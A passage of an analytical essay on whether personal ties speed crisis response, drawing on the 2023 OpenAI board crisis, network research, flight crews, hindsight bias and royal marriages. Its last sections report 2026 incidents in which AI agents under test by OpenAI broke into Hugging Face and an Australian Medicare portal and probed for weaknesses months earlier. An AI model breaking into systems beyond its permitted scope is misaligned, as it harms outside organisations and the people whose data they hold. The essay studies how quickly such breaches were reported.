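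On the rival view, no amount of goodwill would have outweighed the financial interests. Employees had been expecting to sell shares to outside investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal would have fallen through if the company collapsed. Microsoft's plan to hire the team then made the threat to resign believable, because employees could follow Altman at much less financial loss. Microsoft estimated that the plan would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the shares they had not yet fully earned.

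The offer also put pressure on employees who felt no loyalty to Altman. Anyone who expected most colleagues to leave had a good financial reason to sign the letter, since a company without its staff would be worth little. There were also other reasons to sign. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. The 750 signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many employees trusted Altman personally.

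Brockman, Pachocki and several other researchers quit on Friday, before Nadella texted his idea to Altman and two days before Microsoft's public offer. They may have expected a new company or another well-paid job, but Microsoft had not yet offered them one. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had also promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign. Personal loyalty probably explains this early support better than Microsoft's money does, while the job offer and the fear of collapse help explain why the threat to resign became nearly unanimous.

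The directors' best chance was probably on Friday and Saturday, when more evidence or a warning to Nadella might have kept some important people from siding with Altman. Even then, they would have needed a successor whom researchers would follow and Microsoft would accept, and friendlier relations alone probably could not have provided one. Their legal authority was not enough, because it let them remove the chief executive but not stop employees from leaving.

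### The effect on oversight

Altman's contacts also helped settle the crisis quickly. On Tuesday, while he still held no office at OpenAI, he asked Nadella and two other Microsoft executives what they thought of possible directors. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* reports that Nadella opposed two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. By evening Altman had proposed a board of Bret Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

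Musk's complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Microsoft's Shadow Looms Over OpenAI*, described the new directors as "compliant allies" whom Altman had picked and Microsoft had approved. The texts support only part of this. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers "too risky," but Summers joined anyway, and D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Still, Altman's honesty was in question, and he had helped choose the directors who would judge him, in consultation with OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer on the board.

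The new board strengthened its conflict-of-interest rules and set up a whistleblower hotline. But Campbell told the jury she was concerned that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors Nadella had suggested had a safety background, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem.

Accounts conflict on whether safety concerns led the board to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety. But Sutskever had accused Altman in a memo of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence." Both accounts could be true if the directors had no particular unsafe product in mind but thought they could not oversee safety under a chief executive they did not trust.

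Taylor and Summers supervised WilmerHale's review, although OpenAI had earlier published a message in which Altman thanked both for their help during the crisis. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. The review found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The new board expressed full confidence in him. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI released only a summary. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the lawyers weighed the memo's examples.

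## Strong ties, weak ties and brokers

OpenAI's directors got much of their evidence against Sam Altman from one executive, Mira Murati, and they badly misjudged how the rest of the company would react to his firing. They might have done better with a dozen slight acquaintances among the staff than with one well-placed source. Research on networks suggests when many weak ties are likely to be more useful in a crisis, and when a few close relationships are.

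### How weak ties spread news

Granovetter proposed that the stronger the tie between two people, the larger the share of their contacts they have in common. Close friends therefore tend to hear the same news from the same people.

Suppose an official learns that a levee is failing and tells ten people, who each tell everyone they know. Each of the ten has ten contacts, including the official. If the ten are close friends who each know seven of the others, each can tell only two new people, so the second round reaches at most 20. If they are acquaintances from ten separate circles, each can tell nine new people, and the second round reaches 90. Granovetter made this point with the example of a rumor, and argued that removing the average weak tie would hinder the spread of information more than removing the average strong one.

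Granovetter's own data came from job searches, in which a lead can still be useful a week later and the listener risks little by following it up. In an emergency, the listener also has to believe the warning. The neighbor who told Daniel Aldrich's family to leave New Orleans had known them for six weeks at most, so a fairly new tie can be enough when the listener has other reasons to worry and leaving is little trouble.

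A weak tie could have corrected the FDIC's 2008 mistake over its bond guarantee, since an acquaintance on a trading desk could have explained in a sentence when investors expected to be paid.

### When a strong tie is faster

Some kinds of knowledge take much longer to explain than others. Hansen (1999), in *The search-transfer problem*, studied 120 new-product development projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company. The project teams aimed to finish as quickly as possible, so the study bears directly on whether ties shorten delays.

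Hansen distinguished between searching for knowledge and transferring it. For example, a team that needs a better battery can learn from an acquaintance in another division that his colleagues have designed one, which saves the team from searching the whole company. But if the battery works only with adjustments that nobody has written down, its designers may have to spend days teaching the team to use it, and they are more likely to do that for people they know well. Hansen found that weak ties between divisions sped up projects when the knowledge was simple, but slowed them down when it was complex.

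These were months-long projects inside one company, so the size of the effect may differ in an emergency. The distinction still helps explain why central banks took months to arrange the first swap lines but only a weekend to reopen them, since a short call is enough once both sides know the terms. In this way, a procedure written in advance can replace a strong tie by making complex knowledge simple.

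Strong ties may help partly because people trust those they know well. *The Strength of Weak Ties You Can Trust* (2004) proposed that strong ties lead to trust, which helps people get useful knowledge, and surveys in three companies supported its model. Trust also matters when the information is simple but confidential. Paul Tucker needed only a hint from Donald Kohn that the Fed was willing to act, but Kohn would probably not have given it to someone he had just met.

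### The broker's advantage

Burt calls the gap between two unconnected groups a structural hole. He argues that members of a group tend to think alike, so a person with contacts in several groups sees more alternatives and can take an idea that is ordinary in one group to another where it is new.

A broker's advantage depends partly on the two groups he connects not talking to each other directly. If they begin to, they no longer need him, so he has a reason to keep them apart, even though direct contact might help them both in a crisis.

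In *Leadership in a Crisis*, Li et al. (2024) compared leaders who connected separate groups of employees with leaders who left or created gaps between them. They surveyed staff several times during the early outbreak of COVID-19 at 111 restaurants in a chain, with more than 3,000 employees. Where leaders closed the gaps, communication became more cohesive and efficient. These restaurants also recovered better, with faster customer growth and steadily falling personnel costs.

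The crisis lasted months, so some of the useful connections may have formed after it began. Causation could also run the other way. A restaurant in a town with few infections might have kept its staff together and won back its customers whatever its manager did. Still, the results suggest that an organization in trouble benefits more from a leader who introduces people to one another than from one who has to relay every message.

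### Friendships within and between units

David Krackhardt and Robert Stern (1988) used an experimental simulation to test where friendships are most useful. Students ran organizations in which friends worked either mostly in the same unit or mostly in different units. When the organizations faced crises, those with more friendships across units did better.

Unlike in most of the historical cases, the crisis could not have created the friendships, because they existed before the simulated crisis and the researchers decided where to place them. The experiment compared friendships across units with friendships within them, and it is evidence that those across units help more. It did not test whether an organization of friends outperforms one of strangers. Students in a simulation also have much less to lose than officials in a real emergency.

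*Organizational Crises* (2010), a chapter in *Interpersonal Networks in Organizations*, likewise compares a network designed according to theory with one that people form by themselves. It notes that employees who change departments connect units that had no link before, but only haphazardly. The chapter argues that without deliberate design, networks take forms that are "suboptimal, even dysfunctional" for the organization. Granovetter's overlapping circles may be one reason, since people often meet new friends through their existing ones, who tend to work nearby.

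A small example shows the effect of where friendships are placed. Two agencies have five people each, with ten friendships among the ten people. They pass messages only to friends, always by the shortest route.

- **All inside:** The members of each agency form a circle in which everyone is friends with the two people beside them.
- **One between:** Two neighbors in one agency's circle are no longer friends. Instead, the colleague farthest from both of them has a friend in the other agency.
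- **All between:** All ten people form a single circle in which the two agencies alternate, so everyone's friends work for the other agency.

| Placement of the ten friendships | Average steps to a colleague | Average steps to someone in the other agency | If one person is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inside | 1.5 | No route | Still no route |
| One between | 1.75 | 3.4 | No route if either of the two connecting friends is missing |
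| All between | 3 | 2.6 | A route remains, but it may be much longer |

Moving the first friendship makes the largest difference, because it connects two agencies that had no contact and adds only a quarter of a step to the average message within an agency. Moving the other nine shortens the route between the agencies by less than one step and makes communication within each agency much slower. The main benefit of these nine is that the agencies can still reach each other if one person is missing.

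Real agencies also have official channels, and a step can take a minute or half a day.

### Crews that had flown together

Aircraft crews are useful for studying familiarity because researchers can give every crew the same emergency in a simulator. NASA's *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (1986) is a well-known example, although it was designed to study fatigue. Twenty volunteer airline crews flew a simulated trip in which something on the aircraft unexpectedly failed. Half had just finished three busy days of short flights, and the other half had been off duty for at least three days. The crews who had just finished flying were significantly more tired, but they communicated more and an expert observer generally rated their performance as significantly better.

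The likely explanation is that most of the tired crews had spent those three days flying together, while most of the rested crews had not. According to an account quoted on the blog Isegoria, the researchers reanalyzed their data and found that recent flying together mattered far more than fatigue. But they had not assigned crews by familiarity, and the tired pilots also had more recent practice. Three days off is a short break for an experienced pilot, so lack of practice seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

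Real accidents fit the same pattern. Investigators attributed 37 accidents on US airlines between 1978 and 1990 at least partly to the crew. For 16 of these, they knew how long the pilots had been flying together. In seven of the 16, or 44 percent, the captain and first officer were on their first flight together. Based on 1993 figures from four airlines, only 2.8 to 10.5 percent of flights are normally a pair's first together.

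The gap is large, but data are missing for more than half of the accidents, and the airline figures come from a later period. Inexperience may also explain part of the gap. Of the 32 first officers whose time in the job was on record, 17 were in their first year, and new first officers may change partners more often.

Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, found some evidence against keeping crews together. They compared nine US Air Force tanker crews that flew together indefinitely with eight that had teamed up only briefly. All flew the same simulated mission, which included an emergency. The permanent crews made more minor errors (4.4 per mission, compared with 2.6), but the two groups did not differ in major errors or in how well they worked together. Barker and colleagues suggest that performance may decline when crew members become too familiar, perhaps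 because they check one another less.

One significant difference (p = 0.036) among several outcomes, in a study of 17 crews, is weak evidence of such a decline. The study is more useful as a reason not to assume that longer acquaintance is always better. The NASA crews apparently gained their advantage in about three days, so a short period of working together may provide most of the benefit.

### Strangers with clear roles

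Airlines can put strangers in a cockpit because each pilot knows what the other has learned to do. Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer called this "swift trust" in their 1996 work on temporary groups such as film crews. Members start by trusting one another's roles, before they know one another's characters. A first officer who has never met the captain can still expect her to ask for the checklist before takeoff, because every captain has to.

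Barker's newly formed crews had little shared history but handled the emergency at least as well as the permanent ones, which is a serious objection to the naval chiefs' claim that trust "cannot be surged". Their cooperation still depended on the years each pilot had spent learning the same procedures. Preparing for a crisis can therefore mean training people for the same roles without introducing them to one another.

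Swift trust is most likely when roles are clear, everyone wants the same result, and an employer or a licensing authority vouches for each person's competence. Clear roles may partly explain why the fire chief in Oklahoma City stayed in charge after the FBI replaced its senior agent there.

A common procedure is not enough if people disagree about who is in charge. The Washington fire crews at the Pentagon had the same training as the others but followed a different commander. In Watertown, the police shared a goal but had no clear leader.

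Swift trust is also of little use between opponents. Khrushchev knew Kennedy's role, but that gave him no reason to believe Kennedy's promises. People who trust a role can also be wrong about the person who holds it. The reporter John Scali took the KGB's Aleksandr Feklisov for a Kremlin envoy, but Feklisov was apparently speaking for himself.

### Brokers in the historical cases

The historical cases include friends, lunch companions and colleagues who connected groups, and several of them failed when someone needed them.

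| Connection | Type of tie | What it carried | When the broker was missing or unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Sheets, between Mexico's central bank and the Fed | Friendship with Mexico's governor | A request for a swap line | After Sheets left, the Fed gave Canada a permanent line but not Mexico |
| Georgi Bolshakov, between the Kremlin and the Kennedys | Strong tie to Robert Kennedy | Requests and assurances | He passed on false assurances about Cuba |
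| Scali and Feklisov | Weak tie | Possible terms for a settlement | Washington mistook the terms for an official offer |
| Radio coordinators at the World Trade Center | Mostly ties between colleagues | Simple instructions, such as where to meet | People without a formal coordinating role did most of the connecting |
| Louisiana's emergency center, between parishes and federal officials | Working ties | Plans for Katrina | Many parishes dropped out of the calls after the storm |
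| Murati, between OpenAI's staff and directors | Working tie to Ilya Sutskever | Complaints about Altman | Sutskever did not check her claims, and she later worked for Altman's return |

A strong tie makes a message more believable but not more accurate. Bolshakov's friendship with Robert Kennedy was much closer than Scali's acquaintance with Feklisov, but both channels misled Washington.

Losing a broker did the least harm where someone else could take over. The World Trade Center staff could all hear one another on the radio, so a mechanic could pass on an instruction if a dispatcher did not. The Kennedys could do without Bolshakov by late October because Robert Kennedy could meet Dobrynin in person. OpenAI's directors had no similar replacement once Murati turned against their decision. Sutskever, the only one of the four who worked at the company, within days had signed the employees'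 letter demanding Altman's return too.

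## Hindsight and selection in crediting relationships

John Scali's lunches with Aleksandr Feklisov are famous because the Cuban missile crisis was so dangerous and ended without a war. Other reporters had lunch with Soviet agents too, but few historians have reason to study meetings that led nowhere. Arguments for the value of relationships therefore draw heavily on successes, which alone cannot show whether the relationships helped.

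Suppose that 20 crises occur and 10 end well. In nine of those 10, the officials in charge had close ties beforehand. Whether this supports building ties depends on how often officials also had close ties in the 10 crises that ended badly.

| | Ended well | Ended badly | Share that ended well |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If nine of the bad endings had close ties** | | | |
| Close ties | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| No close ties | 1 | 1 | 50% |
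| **If four of the bad endings had close ties** | | | |
| Close ties | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| No close ties | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Close ties made no difference in the first case and were associated with far better results in the second. But someone who interviewed only the officials from the 10 successes would hear about close ties nine times in either case.

*Bankers' Trust* partly avoids this problem because it also covers failures, including the Great Depression and a delay in the early 1960s, when mistrust at the Bank of England held up a swap line that would have helped both Britain and the United States. But selection can also affect who gets interviewed. In the acknowledgments, Aditi Sahasrabuddhe thanks her interviewees for "the connections they shared", which helped her reach policymakers around the world. She apparently found some interviewees through the network whose importance she was studying.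 Officials outside it were probably harder to reach, though she interviewed Duvvuri Subbarao, whose central bank the Fed had refused.

### Knowing how it ended

Participants also judge their relationships after they know the result. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, the psychologist Fischhoff (2003) measured how much such knowledge changes people's judgment. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read nothing about how it ended. The others read one of four possible endings, which Fischhoff presented as true whether or not it was. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the description.

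Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Across four different events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points, with an increase in all 24 comparisons.

The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought had mattered. The description mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of importance, students who had read of a British victory rated this fact 5.78, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. People could easily treat an old friendship between two officials the same way, crediting it if the two prevent a disaster and not mentioning it if they fail.

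Trying to ignore the outcome did not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still rated it 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who had not been told it. In a third, students guessed the answers of others who did not know the outcome, and their guesses were still 8.7 points higher. An interviewer therefore can't solve the problem by asking an official to describe only what he thought at the time.

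People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had students estimate the chances of events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. They later asked the students, without warning, to recall these estimates. For events the students believed had happened, 67 percent of those asked after about two weeks remembered giving higher probabilities than they had, as did 84 percent of those asked after three to six months. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the results only suggest that the bias grows with time. This possibility matters because officials often publish their memoirs years after a crisis.

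FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not confirm the original result. The bias is probably real, but its size may depend on the people and the task. None of these experiments asked about friendships, and the students, unlike officials, did not have their pride at stake.

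*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats hindsight bias as a kind of overconfidence, since people underestimate how much they have to learn. An agency that credits a narrow escape to its director's friendships may overlook its luck or the failure of its radios.

### Friendships that come from the crisis

Successfully handling a crisis together can turn two near-strangers into friends. If they later forget which came first, the friendship can seem to explain the success. After a failure, people are more likely to blame each other, as American and British officials did over Lehman Brothers, and to play down how well they once got on.

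This alone could produce the more impressive figures in the invented example. Suppose close ties made no difference, and officials had them in six of the 10 crises that ended well and six of the 10 that ended badly. Three of the pairs who succeeded as near-strangers become friends and remember the friendship as older than it is. Two of the close pairs who failed fall out and deny having been close. Interviewers would then record close ties in nine of the successes and four of the failures. The success rate would appear to be 69 percent with close ties and 14 percent without them, when it was actually 50 percent for both.

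The power of an office can also produce both the friendships and the quick answers credited to them. Foreign central bankers want to know the chair of the Fed because the Fed can create dollars, and they return the chair's calls for the same reason. Sam Altman likewise knew Satya Nadella largely because their companies did business together. Counting such a person's contacts partly measures the importance of the office.

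### The imperial cousins in July 1914

Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had known each other for decades when their countries went to war. They were third cousins, and Nicholas's wife was Wilhelm's first cousin, according to Lupşor. They wrote to each other in English and signed themselves "Willy" and "Nicky".

Between July 29 and August 1, 1914, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia and Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany exchanged telegrams to try to stop the crisis that followed the assassination of the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand. Nicholas appealed to Wilhelm "in the name of our old friendship" to restrain his allies, and Wilhelm wrote of their "hearty and tender friendship", as quoted in *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1.

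The relationship came before the crisis and let the two men write to each other directly, but it did not prevent the war. One failure does not refute the claim that such ties usually help, but it should be counted among the bad outcomes, and people who collect success stories would miss it.

A defender of personal ties could reply that the friendship was not genuine. Benzell and Cooke write in *A Network of Thrones* (2018) that the two emperors had grown to distrust each other since the death of Queen Victoria, the grandmother of Wilhelm and of Nicholas's wife. The warm language in their telegrams proves little, because rulers wrote that way by convention and could also use it against each other. Germany soon published the telegrams in *The German White-Book* (1914) and, on its title page, accused Russia and its ruler of betraying Germany's confidence.

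The reply is reasonable, but it can lead to another error. If a relationship counts as close when the crisis ends well and as hollow when it ends badly, close relationships will always appear to work. A fair test would have someone rate how close the emperors were from letters written before July 1914, preferably without knowing what happened next.

Family ties were also too common by then to distinguish friends from enemies. In the 1910s, more than 95 percent of pairs of European monarchs were connected through living relatives. King George V of Britain was Wilhelm's first cousin too, although by then he had little influence over his government's policy.

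### Deaths in royal families

While signing the order to mobilize, Wilhelm complained that George and Nicholas had deceived him. "If my grandmother had been alive, she would never have allowed it," he said. Nobody can test his claim about Victoria, who had died in 1901, but Benzell and Cooke tested the general idea on European monarchies from 1495 to 1918 by asking whether war became more likely when a relative who connected two rulers died.

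A simple comparison of 865 pairs of countries found no consistent relationship between rulers' living family ties and war. Rulers often arranged marriages to end or prevent a war, so the countries most likely to fight had an unusually strong reason to form ties. The ties may have had no effect, or this selection may have hidden a benefit instead of exaggerating one.

Looking at deaths avoids much of this problem, because rulers chose when to arrange a marriage but not when a daughter would die in childbirth. According to *Family ties* (2021), a summary by the American Economic Association, the idea came from the sixteenth-century scholar Erasmus, who wrote that a marriage secures peace only until one of the couple dies.

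Benzell and Cooke measured the distance, d, between two rulers as the smallest number of steps from one to the other through living parents, children, siblings and spouses. If one ruler's son is married to the other's daughter, the distance is three, from the first ruler to his son, to the son's wife, to her father. They identified 274 people whose deaths removed a link on such a shortest path. They then excluded 12 whose deaths might have been political, including one duke hit by a cannonball. Their estimate for the effect of a lost connection was:

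Rise in the yearly chance of war = 0.275 × (1/d before − 1/d after)

When no connection remains, 1/d is zero. If two rulers lose their only tie, a marriage between their children, the chance of war in a given year rises by 0.275 × 1/3, or 9.2 percentage points. The published version gives 9.5. Most deaths raised it less because other relatives still connected the two families. A typical death raised the chance of war by 1.65 points, give or take 0.8, which is large because the average pair was at war in only 4 percent of years.

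Deaths of rulers' close relatives in general had no such effect, which suggests that the lost connection mattered more than grief or disorder at court. However, wars were already somewhat more frequent just before the deaths of connecting relatives. Benzell and Cooke plausibly suggest that some of these relatives may have been too ill to help in their last year or two, or that historians may have dated some wars from earlier skirmishes.

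The study is still only a rough guide to friendships between modern officials. Unlike a yearly dinner in Basel, a royal marriage could give each family a claim to the other's throne, and a princess at a foreign court could send information home or serve as a hostage. The effect was also larger in the earlier part of the period, when monarchs had more power. The study measures the harm from losing a tie, which need not equal the benefit of creating one. Benzell and Cooke also looked for an effect of new marriages, but they had too few suitable cases for a clear answer.

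### Benjamin Strong and Montagu Norman

Benjamin Strong's death in October 1928 is the best-known case of a tie between central bankers ending suddenly. Strong had led the New York Fed since 1914 and was a close friend of Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England since 1920. Together they had arranged loans to stabilize European currencies after the First World War. The stock market crashed a year after Strong died, and central banks failed to contain the Depression that followed.

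Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that Strong's death made the Depression worse. They thought he would have understood the banking panics that began in 1930 and supplied banks with enough money to survive them. Without him, the New York Fed lost influence to officials elsewhere in the system who were less willing to act.

Other economists, including Allan Meltzer and David Wheelock, have argued that the Fed did not change course so sharply. In the 1920s its officials had taken low interest rates and little borrowing by banks as signs that money was plentiful. They saw the same signs in 1930 and did little, and Strong might have read them the same way. A third view puts less weight on any one banker. *Bankers' Trust* describes arguments that voters and labor movements had made it harder for governments to put the gold standard first,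 and Charles Kindleberger's view that no country was both able and willing to stabilize the world economy.

Sahasrabuddhe notes that cooperation between New York and London slowed before the crash, when neither country's economic position had changed. This timing fits the loss of Strong and is hard to explain by the Depression. But the Fed was also trying to restrain a stock market boom, which gave it a separate reason to put domestic policy first. Strong's successor, George Harrison, had been his deputy since 1920, so New York kept some of its experience of working with Norman. Strong had also been ill for years. His death was therefore not a clean break like those in the royal families, and it is a single case.

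Even if Friedman and Schwartz were right, their argument is mostly about Strong's judgment and his authority within the Fed. A governor with the same views but no friend in London could have rescued American banks. Strong's friendship with Norman matters more to whether central banks could have lent to one another as the crisis spread across Europe.

The letters between Strong and Norman from the 1920s are better evidence about friendship than Strong's death. In 1926 a loan to Belgium fell through after Strong learned that Belgium's central bank was less independent of its government than he had expected. He wrote that he had no confidence in its governor, Fernand Hautain, who had repeatedly failed to keep New York informed. Louis Franck replaced Hautain that October, Norman wrote to Strong praising the new governor's frankness and good English, and the credit soon followed.

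These letters record what the bankers thought before anyone knew how the loan would turn out. They support the view that personal trust affected who got help, although Belgium may also have dealt with the original objection by then. But Norman's trust in Franck was new and had formed within weeks, which weakens the claim that trust takes years to build.

An account based only on Strong and Norman's successes would leave out a drawback of their friendship. Norman invited mainly bankers he liked to join these loans and kept the governor of the Bank of France, Émile Moreau, at a distance. Kindleberger thought the resulting rivalry risked destabilizing the whole system.

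### Ranking the evidence

A record made at the time protects against hindsight, though not against the other errors. In The American Interest, Philip Zelikow could correct the popular story of the missile crisis because President Kennedy had secretly recorded his conversations. The transcript of the Fed's May 2010 call has the same advantage.

Measuring ties before a crisis excludes friendships that began during it, but doesn't account for other differences between people with many friends and people with few. The sudden loss of a tie is more informative if little else changes. A death in office often doesn't meet this condition, because it removes the official's skill along with his friendships.

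Random assignment is the best safeguard because chance, rather than power or sociability, determines who has ties. No historical crisis has involved random assignment. The student simulation of organizations in crisis comes closest to it.

By these standards, the historical evidence ranks roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in royal families, 1495–1918 | Sudden loss of ties in many pairs of countries | Marriage provided more than friendship |
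| Surveys taken before the 2011 tsunami | Ties measured seven months earlier | Sociable people may differ in other ways |
| Bank shares after Geithner's nomination | Dated meetings and a sudden event | Measures investors' expectations, with few connected firms |
| Strong and Norman's letters | Written at the time, with a later loss of the tie | One pair, and much else changed |
| Fed transcript of May 2010 and cables of October 1962 | Written at the time | No comparison with strangers |
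| Fire crews at the Pentagon and New Orleans organizations after Katrina | Comparisons within one disaster | Rely largely on participants' accounts |
| Frank Jordan on the 1989 earthquake | Ties came before the disaster | One man's memory of a success |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. For example, the Pentagon comparison is better evidence about the speed of an emergency response than the shares of banks are, so someone mainly interested in speed might put it higher.

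The strongest studies concern monarchs and older residents of a Japanese city, while most of the evidence about modern officials is in the lower half of the table. Better records support different conclusions in different cases. The Soviet documents made the back channels of 1962 look less important, whereas the letters about Belgium and the 2010 transcript suggest that personal trust had some influence. An agency could produce stronger evidence whenever a joint exercise has more applicants than places. It could choose participants by lot and, years later, compare how quickly those who attended and those who missed out got answers from other agencies in an emergency.

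## Building relationships before transformative AI

A lottery for places in joint exercises might take years to produce results, because researchers would have to wait for an emergency. People who expect transformative AI soon may have to decide whether to spend time and money on relationships before the results are in. Several writers have already urged them to build such relationships.

### Proposals for researchers, governments and advocates

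*How do we prepare for final crunch time*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, considers the possibility that most work on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) will happen in the last few years before the deadline, when researchers can experiment on much more powerful systems. The author, who described the post as brainstorming, suggests that one way to prepare is to place safety researchers where companies can build the researchers' work into AI systems as they release them.

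A reader replied that many groups of two to four people could get far more done if they trusted one another, knew that they shared the same goals, and had learned how to communicate. The reader thought it would be good to have this in place before crunch time, but called this speculation based on "personal glimpses". Hansen's study of product development gives the idea some support, because weak ties slowed projects that needed complex knowledge. But the airline crews in NASA's simulator apparently gained their advantage from about three days of flying together. If researchers can learn to work together that quickly, they could wait to build these relationships until a crunch period of several months had begun.

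Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the proposal with the most evidence behind it in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House. They want governments to keep technical experts in regular contact, set up back channels between decision-makers, and rehearse crises. They also want companies to expand their emergency channels to national governments, and allied countries to form teams of experts who can respond across borders.

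Their evidence comes from expert interviews and three past crises: the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19. They count the international response to COVID-19 as a failure, so their selection is better than one containing only successes. But only the WannaCry case offers much evidence about informal contacts, which Chatham House concludes "might have improved agility and speed to respond".

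Those contacts did not reach everyone. Some hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. An independent researcher stopped the software from spreading by buying a domain name. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which coordinated the response, was new and had had little time to build relationships. Chatham House attributes the centre's authority to its technical credibility.

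A proposal for advocates comes from the newsletter writer gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*. Members of Congress tend to listen to people they already trust, often their own staff, before they listen to outside experts. Advocacy groups that have spent years getting to know those staff would therefore get a hearing first when a crisis makes new laws possible. gabsherm presents this as a hypothesis and gives three examples of laws that drew on earlier proposals:

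- The bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page plan that the Treasury had drafted months before.
- A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.
- The PATRIOT Act, passed within weeks of September 11, used surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support.

These examples are better evidence for having a text ready than for knowing the right people. Even a ready text did not guarantee passage in 2008, when the House rejected the first bank rescue bill. gabsherm acknowledges that all three laws came from relationships inside government, so they are weak evidence of what outside advocates could achieve. All three also passed, and a fair test would include prepared proposals that Congress ignored after a crisis.

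Safety advocates' opponents can befriend staff too. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI and thinks industry has already built much of the access that safety advocates lack. If befriending staff works, it may currently help AI companies more than safety advocates.

### The Hugging Face breach

Two incidents in 2026 allow a rough estimate of how much time better contacts could have saved. In the first, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

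| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident affects OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents may be responsible. The companies compare their findings. |
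| July 21 | OpenAI makes its role public. |

The Straits Times reports that the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around July 20. This fits OpenAI's account if the newspaper's sources did not count the customer inquiry of July 17, made before OpenAI knew it was involved.

Nine days passed between the start of the breach and the exchange of July 20, but OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day it found the connection. Almost all of the delay came from not knowing there was anything to report, and a friend at Hugging Face could not have shortened it.

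A friend at OpenAI might have been more useful to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server, and an informal question about it could have led OpenAI to check its own systems sooner. It is unclear when the investigators noticed the name, so asking might have saved several days or no time at all.

OpenAI attributes the discovery to the alert and to stolen credentials that both companies had identified, and does not credit a personal relationship. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration "on this and other topics", according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026). The companies were evidently on good enough terms to work together afterwards.

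Outsiders noticed other warning signs. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026) reports that in September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent German researcher, found traces of suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face from as early as May 13. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, though researchers thought the activity went further than OpenAI had described. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching it in May could have prevented the July breach. That judgment may partly reflect hindsight, but a company that wants early warnings has reason to make it easy for strangers to send them.

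### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI then reviewed its earlier tests and found that an agent had broken into an Australian government portal in June. The portal publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister gave to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed. All dates are in Australian time.

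| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach internally | June 19 to August 12 | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days |
| Staff see the email | September 10 to 11 | Almost 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | September 11 to 15 | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | September 15 to 19 | 4 days |

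Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the delay before the email at 84 days, one more than the table, because it starts from June 18, the US date.

OpenAI had sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which also attracted hoaxes. Someone who knew an official at Services Australia could have saved most of the 36 hours and, by persuading the agency to take the message seriously, perhaps part of the next four days. Knowing someone there could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

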